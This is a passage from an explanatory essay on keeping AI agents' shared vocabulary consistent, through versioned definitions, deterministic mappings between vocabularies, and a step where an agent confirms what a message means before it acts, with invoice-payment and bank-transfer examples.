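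Versioned definitions address changes in what a term covers. On the analytics platform, nothing prevented one agent from using version 1 of the list of factory stations while another used version 2. If each message included the version of the definitions it used, software could stop the exchange when the versions differed. Yuan and colleagues propose versioned mappings between vocabularies, which always give the same result for the same input and record which rule they applied. For example, a mapping could translate "large" into "at least 10,000 euros" under the bank's old policy and "at least 5,000 euros" under the new one.

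As with library releases, naming a version may have little effect unless software enforces that version or the agent receives the definition itself. Agents given the full text may still apply it differently, as the scores for company earnings calls showed. An operator can give both agents the same dated definition and then audit how they apply it.

### Asking before acting

An agent can also describe what it thinks a message refers to before it acts. If the newer agent writes "Pay the Corvane invoice", the older agent might reply, "I will pay Corvane, the courier firm, for deliveries in March." The newer agent could then correct any mistake before the older agent pays.

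According to holistic theories, a word's meaning depends on its connections to everything else the speaker believes or associates with it. Critics object that no two speakers share all of these connections, so nobody could ever understand anyone else. Rapaport replies in *What Did You Mean by That?* that speakers can use this kind of exchange to negotiate meanings when they differ. Two models with different training text will never have exactly the same associations with "Corvane", but to pay the invoice they only need to settle which firm it came from.

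This is a philosophical argument and not a test of agents. The method adds a message each time, so an operator might require it only for actions that are hard to reverse. The method works only if the reply exposes the difference. "I will hold every transfer that is large under bank policy" would sound right to both agents, whatever limit each applies. The newer agent would learn more by asking, "Would you hold a transfer of 7,000 euros?"
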